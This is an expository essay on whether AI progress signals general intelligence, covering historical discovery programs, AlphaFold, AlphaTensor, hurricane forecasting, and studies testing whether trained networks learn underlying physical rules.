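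The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. Mitchell explains that Dreyfus used the term for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards real intelligence. She lists it first among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. In her view, the obstacle has always been AI's lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

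Kurzweil and Dreyfus disagree about whether the methods behind early successes will keep working as tasks become broader. An early success is compatible with either outcome. The same methods might continue to work, though progress would become slower and require more resources. Or broader tasks might need completely different methods, just as someone climbing a tree gets closer to the moon but needs another way to reach it.

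In the 1950s, machine translation researchers quickly built electronic dictionaries, and many thought a working translator was close. Bar-Hillel later observed that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. Five US government agencies spent about $20 million on the research, and in 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences found no prospect of useful machine translation. Computers eventually learned to translate well, largely from examples instead of dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Dreyfus was right to doubt the early methods, but their failure didn't show that the goal was out of reach.

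Language models give Kurzweil some support. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, where it did well. The design is now the basis of nearly all leading chatbots and of systems that write code and prove theorems. But Kurzweil had expected engineers to broaden AI partly by combining many methods in complex programs. Much of the breadth came instead from training one kind of network on a huge variety of text.

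Progress since 2021 also weakens Mitchell's case. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT and then to far more capable models, so it now looks reasonable to call GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Common sense is also less of a barrier than it was in 2021, since the best models correctly answer nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their remaining errors are mostly visual, which fits the second fallacy Mitchell describes, assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines.

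Hofstadter's views changed too. Quartz's *Douglas Hofstadter on why AI is far from intelligent* (2017) reports that he still did not consider any existing AI intelligent. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes a later interview in which he says the speed of progress caught him off guard.

A single impressive result is not a safe basis for inferring progress toward general ability. Deep Blue's victory was more spectacular than anything GPT-3 did, but chess programs did not develop into general ones. GPT-3 was better evidence of progress because it could attempt many kinds of written task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. It did many of these tasks badly, but it had some of the breadth that Deep Blue lacked.

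### Strange intelligence

People's abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Someone who can prove a theorem, for example, can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI will often break these patterns, and they call such AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one domain and worse than a child in another. Even within a single domain, it can combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make.

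Their definition of general intelligence, like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, depends on success in a wide range of environments, so one success can't establish it. Their main example is IQ tests. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but a high score is evidence of wider ability in people only because the abilities involved tend to go together in humans. Using the same tests to judge an AI assumes that this is also true of machines, which is a statistical version of the premise that Deep Blue refuted.

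Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally critical of people who dismiss an AI because of one ridiculous error. Researchers can make an image classifier give a photograph a completely different label by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. This finding counts against critics who concluded from such errors that the classifiers had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that people lack general intelligence.

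Mitchell takes such errors as a sign that the networks don't understand their data, at least not in the way people do. The two views are compatible, because a system can be general without understanding things as people do. The errors still show that people can't predict where the system will fail from what they find difficult themselves.

How strongly a silly mistake counts against general ability depends on whether we expect a general AI's abilities to follow the human pattern. Suppose a system is equally likely to be general or narrow, and a narrow system would make a certain silly mistake with probability 0.5. If a general system would make it as rarely as a person, say with probability 0.01, seeing the mistake lowers the probability that the system is general from 50% to about 2%. If a general system's abilities don't follow the human pattern and it would make the mistake with probability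 0.3, the probability falls only to about 38%.

This reasoning could excuse any failure, since a defender can always call the latest mistake strange. Defining general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do prevents that. A system that fails at most kinds of task is not general, however well it does the rest, so many failures of different kinds count against generality, even though a single failure doesn't settle the question.

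Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and write that nobody should use a test of one capacity to generalise about a system's overall abilities. This is good advice when engineers built the system for the test or when its preparation is unknown. It is too strict when a system succeeds at a task nobody prepared it for and the developers report every attempt, because a narrow system would be unlikely to succeed under those conditions.

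## How do purpose-built discovery systems reach their results?

Before a purpose-built system starts work, its engineers choose how to represent the problem, what counts as success, which data or rules to give the system, and how to check its answers. The system contributes whatever it finds within those limits, which in the early discovery programs was sometimes less than it appeared.

### Early programs

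In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without a set problem to solve. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, with reasons for doing each, and worked on the most promising one. One task was to look for a generalisation of prime numbers, because primes had proved so useful. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 can be broken down into primes in only one way, though it could not prove it.

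Many of AM's other concepts were worthless. One was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and puts the answer, true or false, into a set. After a while, AM stopped finding anything good. Lenat's first explanation was that his heuristics suited sets, and that AM couldn't invent new ones for the fields it had moved into, such as number theory. So he built a second program, Eurisko, that could modify its own heuristics.

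In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's success largely to the programming language it used, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and invented new concepts mostly by making small changes to these programs. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small change often produced another meaningful concept. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then doing the same with the rest of each list. If AM deletes the comparison of items, the program tests only whether the lists are equally long, which is a step towards the idea of number. A similar deletion from a description of a ship or a disease would usually produce nonsense.

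So AM owed many of its discoveries to a good match between language and subject that Lenat had not planned. In Eurisko, he had to create the match deliberately by dividing each heuristic into dozens of small parts, so that changing one part would usually give a sensible result. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

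The 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture depended on human preparation of another kind. A *Boolean algebra* is a system that obeys the basic rules of logic, such as the rule that "not not x" means the same as x. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations were enough to imply all those rules. Two of them state that order and grouping make no difference when one joins statements with "or". The third is:

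not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, but nobody solved it. In the early 1980s Steve Winker made it easier by proving that the conjecture would follow if the three equations guaranteed that there are two elements C and D for which not(C or D) equals not C. He did this proof by hand, using ideas from computer searches. In October 1996, after about a week of computing, William McCune's program EQP proved that they do. EQP derived new equations by repeatedly combining ones it already had, and discarded any that were too long. McCune had built the rules about order and grouping into the way EQP matched equations, so it didn't have to treat every rearrangement as a new equation.

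Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, also notes that McCune's proof worked by establishing conditions that others had shown to be sufficient. EQP still proved something that good mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years. But it needed no information about why its target mattered, because applying fixed rules very quickly was enough to find the proof.

The Robot Scientist project automated laboratory work as well as reasoning. Its robot Adam looked for the yeast genes responsible for certain enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Adam used a model of yeast chemistry to propose candidate genes, then tested them by growing strains that lacked those genes. Its builders write in Scientific American that it could start about 1,000 combinations of strain and growth medium a day, and that they chose a field that "lends itself to automation". King, Rowland and colleagues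 (2009) report in *The Automation of Science* that they confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. Adam made 12 discoveries, which Ross King called modest but real, according to Strickland (2009) in *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*.

### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

AM's builder wrote its heuristics himself. AlphaFold's builders had the system learn most of its rules from data, but they thought carefully about the form those rules could take. AlphaFold 2, the version that did so well in 2020, takes more as input than the sequence of one protein.

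The program first searches databases, one of which contains more than two billion sequences, for similar sequences from other organisms. It lines up the matches in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. Evolution leaves clues in these sequences about which parts of a protein touch. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 57 are in contact. If a mutation makes the first bigger, the protein may no longer fit together unless the second becomes smaller. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space although they are far apart in the chain. If laboratories have already solved the structure of a similar protein, the program can use that too.

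AlphaFold keeps a second table, the *pair representation*, with an entry for every pair of positions. A chain of 100 amino acids has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two positions relate, such as how far apart they may be.

A stack of 48 network blocks, each called an Evoformer, then refines both tables. Every block uses the related sequences to update the pairs, and the pairs to reinterpret the sequences. It also makes the pairs more consistent with one another. For example, if A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. Jumper and colleagues arranged the network's connections in triangles, so that the entries for A–B and B–C help to update the entry for A–C. They left the network to learn these updates in training and did not program in the distance rule.

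The *structure module* converts the refined tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece with its own position and orientation, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them until they form a structure. The chain may break along the way, so the module can correct one region without moving the others. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network several times.

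To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules that converted the tables into a shape after every block. For a bacterial protein named LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all its blocks before it reached a good structure. AlphaFold therefore does something like a search on hard proteins, although it has no verifier to check whether it is getting closer.

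AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy by giving a confidence score for every amino acid in a predicted structure. On 10,795 protein chains that were newer than its training data, these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network and used the scores to choose the best prediction for each protein. To get more training data, they used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on the more confident predictions together with real structures from the Protein Data Bank.

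In the 2020 CASP test, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Its accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues think the network needs the relatives to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it. AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of protein chain.

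Later systems concentrate on such combinations. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories at the CASP meeting in Rome in November 2026, including single proteins and complexes involving antibodies. The article relies on information from the centre itself. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a huge open atlas of structures predicted by another program, ESMFold2.

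General-purpose models can now predict protein structures too. Ouyang reports in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that they beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests under the same conditions. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that the best coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases they did much worse, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Ouyang attributes the models' success mostly to recall. The agents' need for databases is weak evidence for that, because AlphaFold needs them as well. Their poor choices are stronger evidence, because AlphaFold's confidence scores are a fairly good guide to its own mistakes.

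### Strassen's trick

AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. Computers do this constantly, for instance in graphics and in running neural networks. To multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, one combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the answer is:

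| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | ae + bg | af + bh |
| Bottom row | ce + dg | cf + dh |

This takes eight multiplications, and for a long time nobody had reason to think that fewer would do. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and multiply it by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Strassen's seven products are:

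| Product | In this example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

The rest is addition and subtraction:

- Top left: m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19
- Top right: m₃ + m₅ = −2 + 24 = 22
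- Bottom left: m₂ + m₄ = 35 + 8 = 43
- Bottom right: m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50

The ordinary method gives the same four numbers. Strassen's method uses many more additions, so it isn't worth using on a matrix this small. It helps with large ones because the letters can stand for blocks of numbers instead of single numbers, and multiplying two big blocks takes far longer than adding them. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, so one can use the method on the blocks and again each time two blocks are multiplied. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using the method ten levels deep reduces the number from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

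### How AlphaTensor searches for such tricks

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search into a single-player game. The board is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products make up each entry of the answer. For 2-by-2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and a position in the answer. Eight cells contain a 1, and the rest contain 0. For example, the cell for a, f and top right contains a 1 because the top-right entry of the answer includes the product af.

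Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the places in the answer where their product will go. The game then subtracts the matching pattern from the grid. For example, Strassen's m₃ is a(f − h), which goes into the top-right and bottom-right places. This move clears the cell for a, f and top right, but it also puts unwanted numbers into three other cells, which other moves have to cancel. The game ends when every cell is zero, which takes seven moves with Strassen's method. The player loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the best score.

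Any game that ends with an empty grid gives a correct way to multiply matrices, so the rules of the game are enough to verify the answer and no person has to check it.

AlphaTensor plays its game using the method that AlphaZero used for chess and Go. A neural network takes the current grid, suggests moves and estimates how many more it will take to finish. A search program tries out sequences of the suggested moves and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. The network trains on the finished games, and its better suggestions improve the next search. Google DeepMind (2022) notes that AlphaTensor started without any known fast algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's along the way.

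AlphaZero's method was not enough by itself, because chess and Go offer hundreds of possible moves at most, while AlphaTensor's game usually offers more than a trillion. Fawzi and colleagues designed a new network for tensors and restricted the numbers a move could contain, for example to whole numbers from −2 to 2. Since taking a tensor apart is hard but building one is easy, they added up random moves to produce 5 million tensors with known solutions for the network to imitate. They also had AlphaTensor play the same problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since a solution to any of them can be converted into a solution to the original.

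AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. It works only in arithmetic *modulo 2*, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best result for this size was still 49, though AlphaEvolve later reached 48 by using complex numbers. AlphaTensor did improve on known methods in ordinary arithmetic for some other sizes, such as multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. These results concern particular small sizes. How the work grows for very large matrices is a separate question, which OpenAI's models settled in 2026.

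In one case, AlphaTensor found efficient ways to multiply a special kind of matrix by a list of numbers, but only for a few small sizes. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in its solutions, extended it to every size and proved that it always works. Their method needs about half as many multiplications as the best earlier one.

### What people supplied and what the machine supplied

| System | Representation | Goal | Data or knowledge | How people could check the result | What the machine supplied |
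|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts as short Lisp programs | Interesting concepts, as judged by the heuristics | About 100 concepts and 250 heuristics | Comparison with known mathematics | Choice of tasks, new concepts and conjectures |
| EQP | Equations | Winker's condition | Robbins's three equations | Each step follows fixed rules | The chain of steps |
| Adam | A model of yeast chemistry | Genes for particular enzymes | Known biology and a stock of yeast strains | Experiments by hand | Hypotheses, choice of experiments, and measurements |
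| AlphaFold 2 | Tables of sequences and pairs, and pieces in space | Structures that match real ones | The Protein Data Bank and sequence databases | Laboratory structures | The learned relationship between sequence and shape |
| AlphaTensor | A tensor and the moves that change it | An empty grid in as few moves as possible | The rules, and a program for making solved examples | The grid is empty | A strategy for the game, and the algorithms |

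People supplied the representation and the goal in every case. Choosing these is most of what a system must do to meet the framing criterion for general reasoning, so none of these successes is much evidence that a machine can frame a problem. Adam comes closest because it chose its own hypotheses and experiments, but its builders had decided what form a hypothesis could take.

Machines also do more of the work now because they learn some of the knowledge they use. Lenat had to write rules for what makes a concept interesting, and AM stopped making discoveries once it had exhausted them. AlphaFold learned which changes in a sequence go with which shapes, and AlphaTensor learned how to play its game well. Their builders could not have supplied this knowledge, so people did not do all the real work in advance.

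### A general method is not a general system

AlphaTensor extends AlphaZero's method from board games to matrix multiplication. Engineers had trained a separate network for each game. For matrix multiplication, they had to train another, which can't do anything else, and also adapt the method.

A trained system can still have some generality within its domain. Fawzi and colleagues trained a single AlphaTensor network on matrices of many sizes, up to 5 by 5. It did better than networks trained on one size, so what it learned from some sizes helped with others, which is an example of near transfer. They also reused the method for a different goal, finding algorithms that run fast on a particular chip, by adding the measured running time to the score. They had to train again for this, and the algorithms found for one chip did less well on another.

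EQP can be reused on new problems without retraining. A person gives it a new problem by writing a short file with different equations. It can attempt any problem stated as equations, so in this respect it is more general than AlphaFold, although it would fail at most hard ones. Eurisko worked in eight domains, including naval fleet design, but Lenat had to engineer a suitable representation for new domains before the program could discover anything in them.

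A method's success in many domains is good evidence that people can put many problems into the same form. It provides little evidence about whether any of the trained systems can reason outside its own domain, because a person adapted the method to each new domain. If an AI could choose the representation, write the scoring rule and train the new network itself, the method would become part of a general system.

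### Forecasting hurricanes

Purpose-built systems remain the best tools in some fields, despite the progress of general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is a current example. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) explains how it works.

WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both a storm's path and its strength, which used to require two kinds of physics-based model. Global models are good at predicting the path, which depends on winds across a large part of the planet, but their grids are too coarse to capture the storm's core, so they underestimate its strength. Regional models simulate the core in finer detail and predict strength better, but they are worse at predicting the path.

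The weather model starts with the state of the whole atmosphere at two moments six hours apart. Each state consists of 84 measurements, such as wind and temperature at various heights, for every point on a grid with a spacing of about 28 kilometres. From these the model predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as a new starting point and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Small random changes to the network at each step make each forecast different, so forecasters can run the model 50 or 1,000 times to estimate how likely each outcome is.

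People supplied two sets of training data: about 20 terabytes of past global weather, and a table of about 10 megabytes in which experts had recorded nearly 5,000 storms over decades. The network works with maps rather than tables, so Alet and colleagues converted each storm record into a patch on the map around the storm's centre, and wrote a separate program to turn the predicted patches back into storm paths. Learning from both sets at once helped the model to predict both paths and wind speeds. The model learned the relationship between the two sets itself, and part of it surprised experts, who had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required a very fine grid. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question how the model can forecast strength from such coarse data.

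For storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading global physics model and 335 for GenCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind speed were about 7 kilometres an hour more accurate than those of a leading regional model.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well in live use, where nobody could have tuned it to the answers. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to September 6, it predicted storm paths better than every other publicly available model, and its five-day forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models initially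 predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

WeatherNext Cyclones has a smaller lead in forecasting storm strength. Lowry found that it only matched the official forecasts and did worse than a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. Alet and colleagues found that averaging their model with conventional ones improved on the conventional average by 28% for a storm's path but only 6% for its strength. They conclude that physics-based models still add substantial value when forecasting strength. WeatherNext Cyclones also depends on the European weather centre's estimate of the current atmosphere, and it doesn't predict rainfall or flooding from the sea.

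Alet and colleagues expect the same approach to work for other dangerous weather, such as extreme heat and heavy rain. As with AlphaZero, the method would carry over, but somebody would still have to collect decades of heatwave records, decide how to draw them on a map and train the network again.

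## Do purpose-built systems learn principles that hold outside their training data?

A system can make accurate predictions without having learned the rule behind its data. Without air resistance, a dropped ball falls 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds. A program could store the measured distance for every hundredth of a second up to three seconds and connect neighbouring entries with straight lines. Its answers within that range would be practically the same as the formula's. For ten seconds, however, it would extend its last line and answer about 250 metres instead of the correct 490.

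Tests below three seconds cannot expose the table, however many are run, because the table and the rule give the same answers there. Experimenters need a case where the two give different answers. They can also look inside a network for the quantities that the rule uses, or train it on a second task that depends on the same rule. A system could pass all these tests and still be narrow. For example, a protein program that had mastered the physics of molecules would be useless for other tasks.

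### Pockets where the molecule no longer fits

Many drugs work by settling into a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shape of a protein and the position of a drug molecule inside it together, as do other *co-folding* programs. On a standard benchmark, without being given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier program.

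*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether four co-folding programs change their predictions when a protein's pocket can no longer bind its molecule. The main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, which cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. Masters and colleagues changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three different ways and used each program to predict the structure again. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each pocket.

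| Amino acids in the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Natural ones | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | ATP entirely in the pocket (two programs) or shifted but still drawn to it (two programs) |
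| Ones with very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |

Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea that the systems learned physics. The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone and stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation.

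The programs had seen CDK2 with ATP in training, so they might have memorised that pair. Masters and colleagues repeated the test with an enzyme and inhibitor that were in none of the training sets. Three programs again left the molecule almost where it had been, and the fourth never placed it correctly. The researchers also altered the binding pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its more confident predictions, 78% placed the molecule correctly in the natural protein, and 42% to 52% still placed it in its original position after the changes.

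The most likely reason is that most of the programs' input hardly changed. The programs rely heavily on related sequences and known structures from databases, and a protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same closest relatives. Masters and colleagues give this explanation and call the failure unsurprising.

The programs' errors are partly understandable, because evolution would hardly ever produce such pockets and a database of solved complexes contains few examples of molecules that fail to bind. The programs also responded to some changes. When Masters and colleagues modified a sugar with chemical groups that stopped it from forming hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket as groups were added, while another program, Chai-1, moved it out after the first group. They count this in Chai-1's favour, but in their simulation the sugar with one added group was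 still bound 81% of the time.

The review *Beyond rigid docking* suggests that co-folding programs probably learn fundamental principles of how molecules interact because they are trained on varied molecules. Its evidence is their high benchmark scores, but programs could also score well by relying on familiar patterns. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that four programs were more accurate on test cases that were more similar to their training data. This is easier to explain if the programs rely on familiar patterns than if they learned general principles.

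Predicted structures can still be useful when the network hasn't learned the physics. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new binding molecules in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many good candidates as laboratory structures did. Developers can also improve predicted structures by supplying physical rules themselves. According to *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification*, the program Boltz-2x uses one such rule to steer its predictions away from overlapping atoms as it makes them.

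### Proteins with two folds

Most proteins in AlphaFold's training data have one known shape, but some can switch between two. A program that had learned which forces hold a protein together should be able to find both. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 such proteins. Both shapes of most of these proteins were probably in the training data. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and with AlphaFold 3. The combined predictions included both shapes for only 32 proteins, or 35%.

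In about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, AlphaFold found that shape for only one protein. That protein is a distant relative of RfaH, a bacterial protein that was probably in the training data. Of the RfaH relatives tested, it had the switching section most similar to RfaH's. The exact success rate means little because only seven proteins were tested and five belong to one family, but the failures were consistent. For example, 98.8% of the predictions for Sa1, an engineered protein that changes shape with temperature, had the same shape.

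A more revealing test used the switching section at the end of RfaH itself. This section can be a bundle of spirals in the complete protein, but it folds into a flat sheet on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave a fast version of AlphaFold 2 only this section's sequence, with no related sequences and no repeated passes through the network. All 25 predictions were spirals, which is the wrong shape for the isolated section. The network had apparently associated the sequence with a shape from its training data.

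The best evidence that purpose-built systems can learn principles that hold outside their training data comes from *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, by Wayment-Steele and colleagues. They grouped a protein's relatives by sequence similarity and ran AlphaFold 2 on each group separately, so that different groups could produce different predicted shapes. For KaiB, a protein with two shapes, the method predicted that one variant would prefer the opposite shape from the best-studied variant, and laboratory measurements confirmed this. The team also designed three mutations to flip another KaiB protein into its second shape, and the mutations worked in the laboratory.

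Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, object that choosing related sequences at random works better than grouping them, and that the method wrongly predicts that some single-shape KaiB proteins switch between two shapes. Chakravarty and colleagues could also reproduce all the KaiB predictions from single sequences, which suggests that AlphaFold was recalling known structures. These objections give good reason to doubt Wayment-Steele's explanation of why the method works, and to trust the method less. They don't account for the designed mutations, which were a successful prediction about a new sequence, but AlphaFold only had to choose between KaiB's two known shapes.

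A more direct test for recall is to retrain the network on fewer structures. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, did this for eight fold-switching proteins using CFold, a program with AlphaFold 2's design but a smaller training set. They concluded that when AlphaFold 2 successfully predicted second shapes, it did so because it had trained on them. The journal version limits this conclusion to *some fold-switched conformations*.

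### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

A protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest energy. Predicting its structure from physics therefore requires estimating the energy of any given shape and searching the enormous number of possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned to estimate the energy and needed related sequences only for the search.

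One test of this used 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes of varying quality. AlphaFold received a protein's sequence and one candidate at a time, without any related sequences, and its confidence scores determined the ranking of the candidates. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true order. A network designed to judge protein structures reached 0.831, and Rosetta, a program with a hand-written energy formula, reached 0.760.

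The candidate structures that AlphaFold ranked first averaged 0.933 on a scale where 1 means identical to the real structure, but its predictions of those structures from the sequences alone averaged only 0.408. It could therefore rank good structures highly even when it couldn't produce them from the sequence. Roney and Ovchinnikov then connected two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and one to evaluate them, which substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

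AlphaFold might rank structures of familiar proteins well through recall, so another test used the candidate structures from the 2020 CASP contest. AlphaFold beat every method that had entered the contest's ranking category. This is good evidence that it had learned something about how sequences fit shapes that holds for new proteins.

Roney and Ovchinnikov specify that by "energy" they mean a score that is best near the real structure, not the physical quantity. The difference matters for fold-switching proteins, which have two real shapes. When Chakravarty and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to choose between the two, it picked the one with lower physical energy half the time, no better than chance. Most of Roney and Ovchinnikov's poor candidates were shapes that the protein never takes. AlphaFold can apparently reject those, but it can't identify which of two real shapes is more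 stable.

*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reaches a similar view using a third kind of test, which compared AlphaFold's scores for whether proteins would bind to LC8 with the measured strength of binding. The two correlated, but the paper describes the learned energy function as unlikely to resemble nature's, except near the lowest points. If so, AlphaFold should score natural structures accurately and do badly on an artificial pocket full of phenylalanine, as it did.

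### A network trained on orbits

Proteins are a difficult test because nobody can write down the exact rule a network should have learned, whereas the rule for planets is short. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve.

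In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation or only how to continue orbits accurately.

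Vafa and colleagues' method depends on *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a system tends to pick up from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines what happens next. A network that relies on the state should easily learn any simple quantity calculated from it, and should give similar answers for similar states. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 such quantities, trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each, and compared each copy's answers with those of a program that had direct access to the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

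They also trained the network to predict the force itself. They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its answers implied. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
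| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. The search was capable of finding the right law, since it did so in all five samples when applied to a simple program that had access to the state. However, the network probably doesn't contain anything like cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and we would expect a strange one when no short formula fits.

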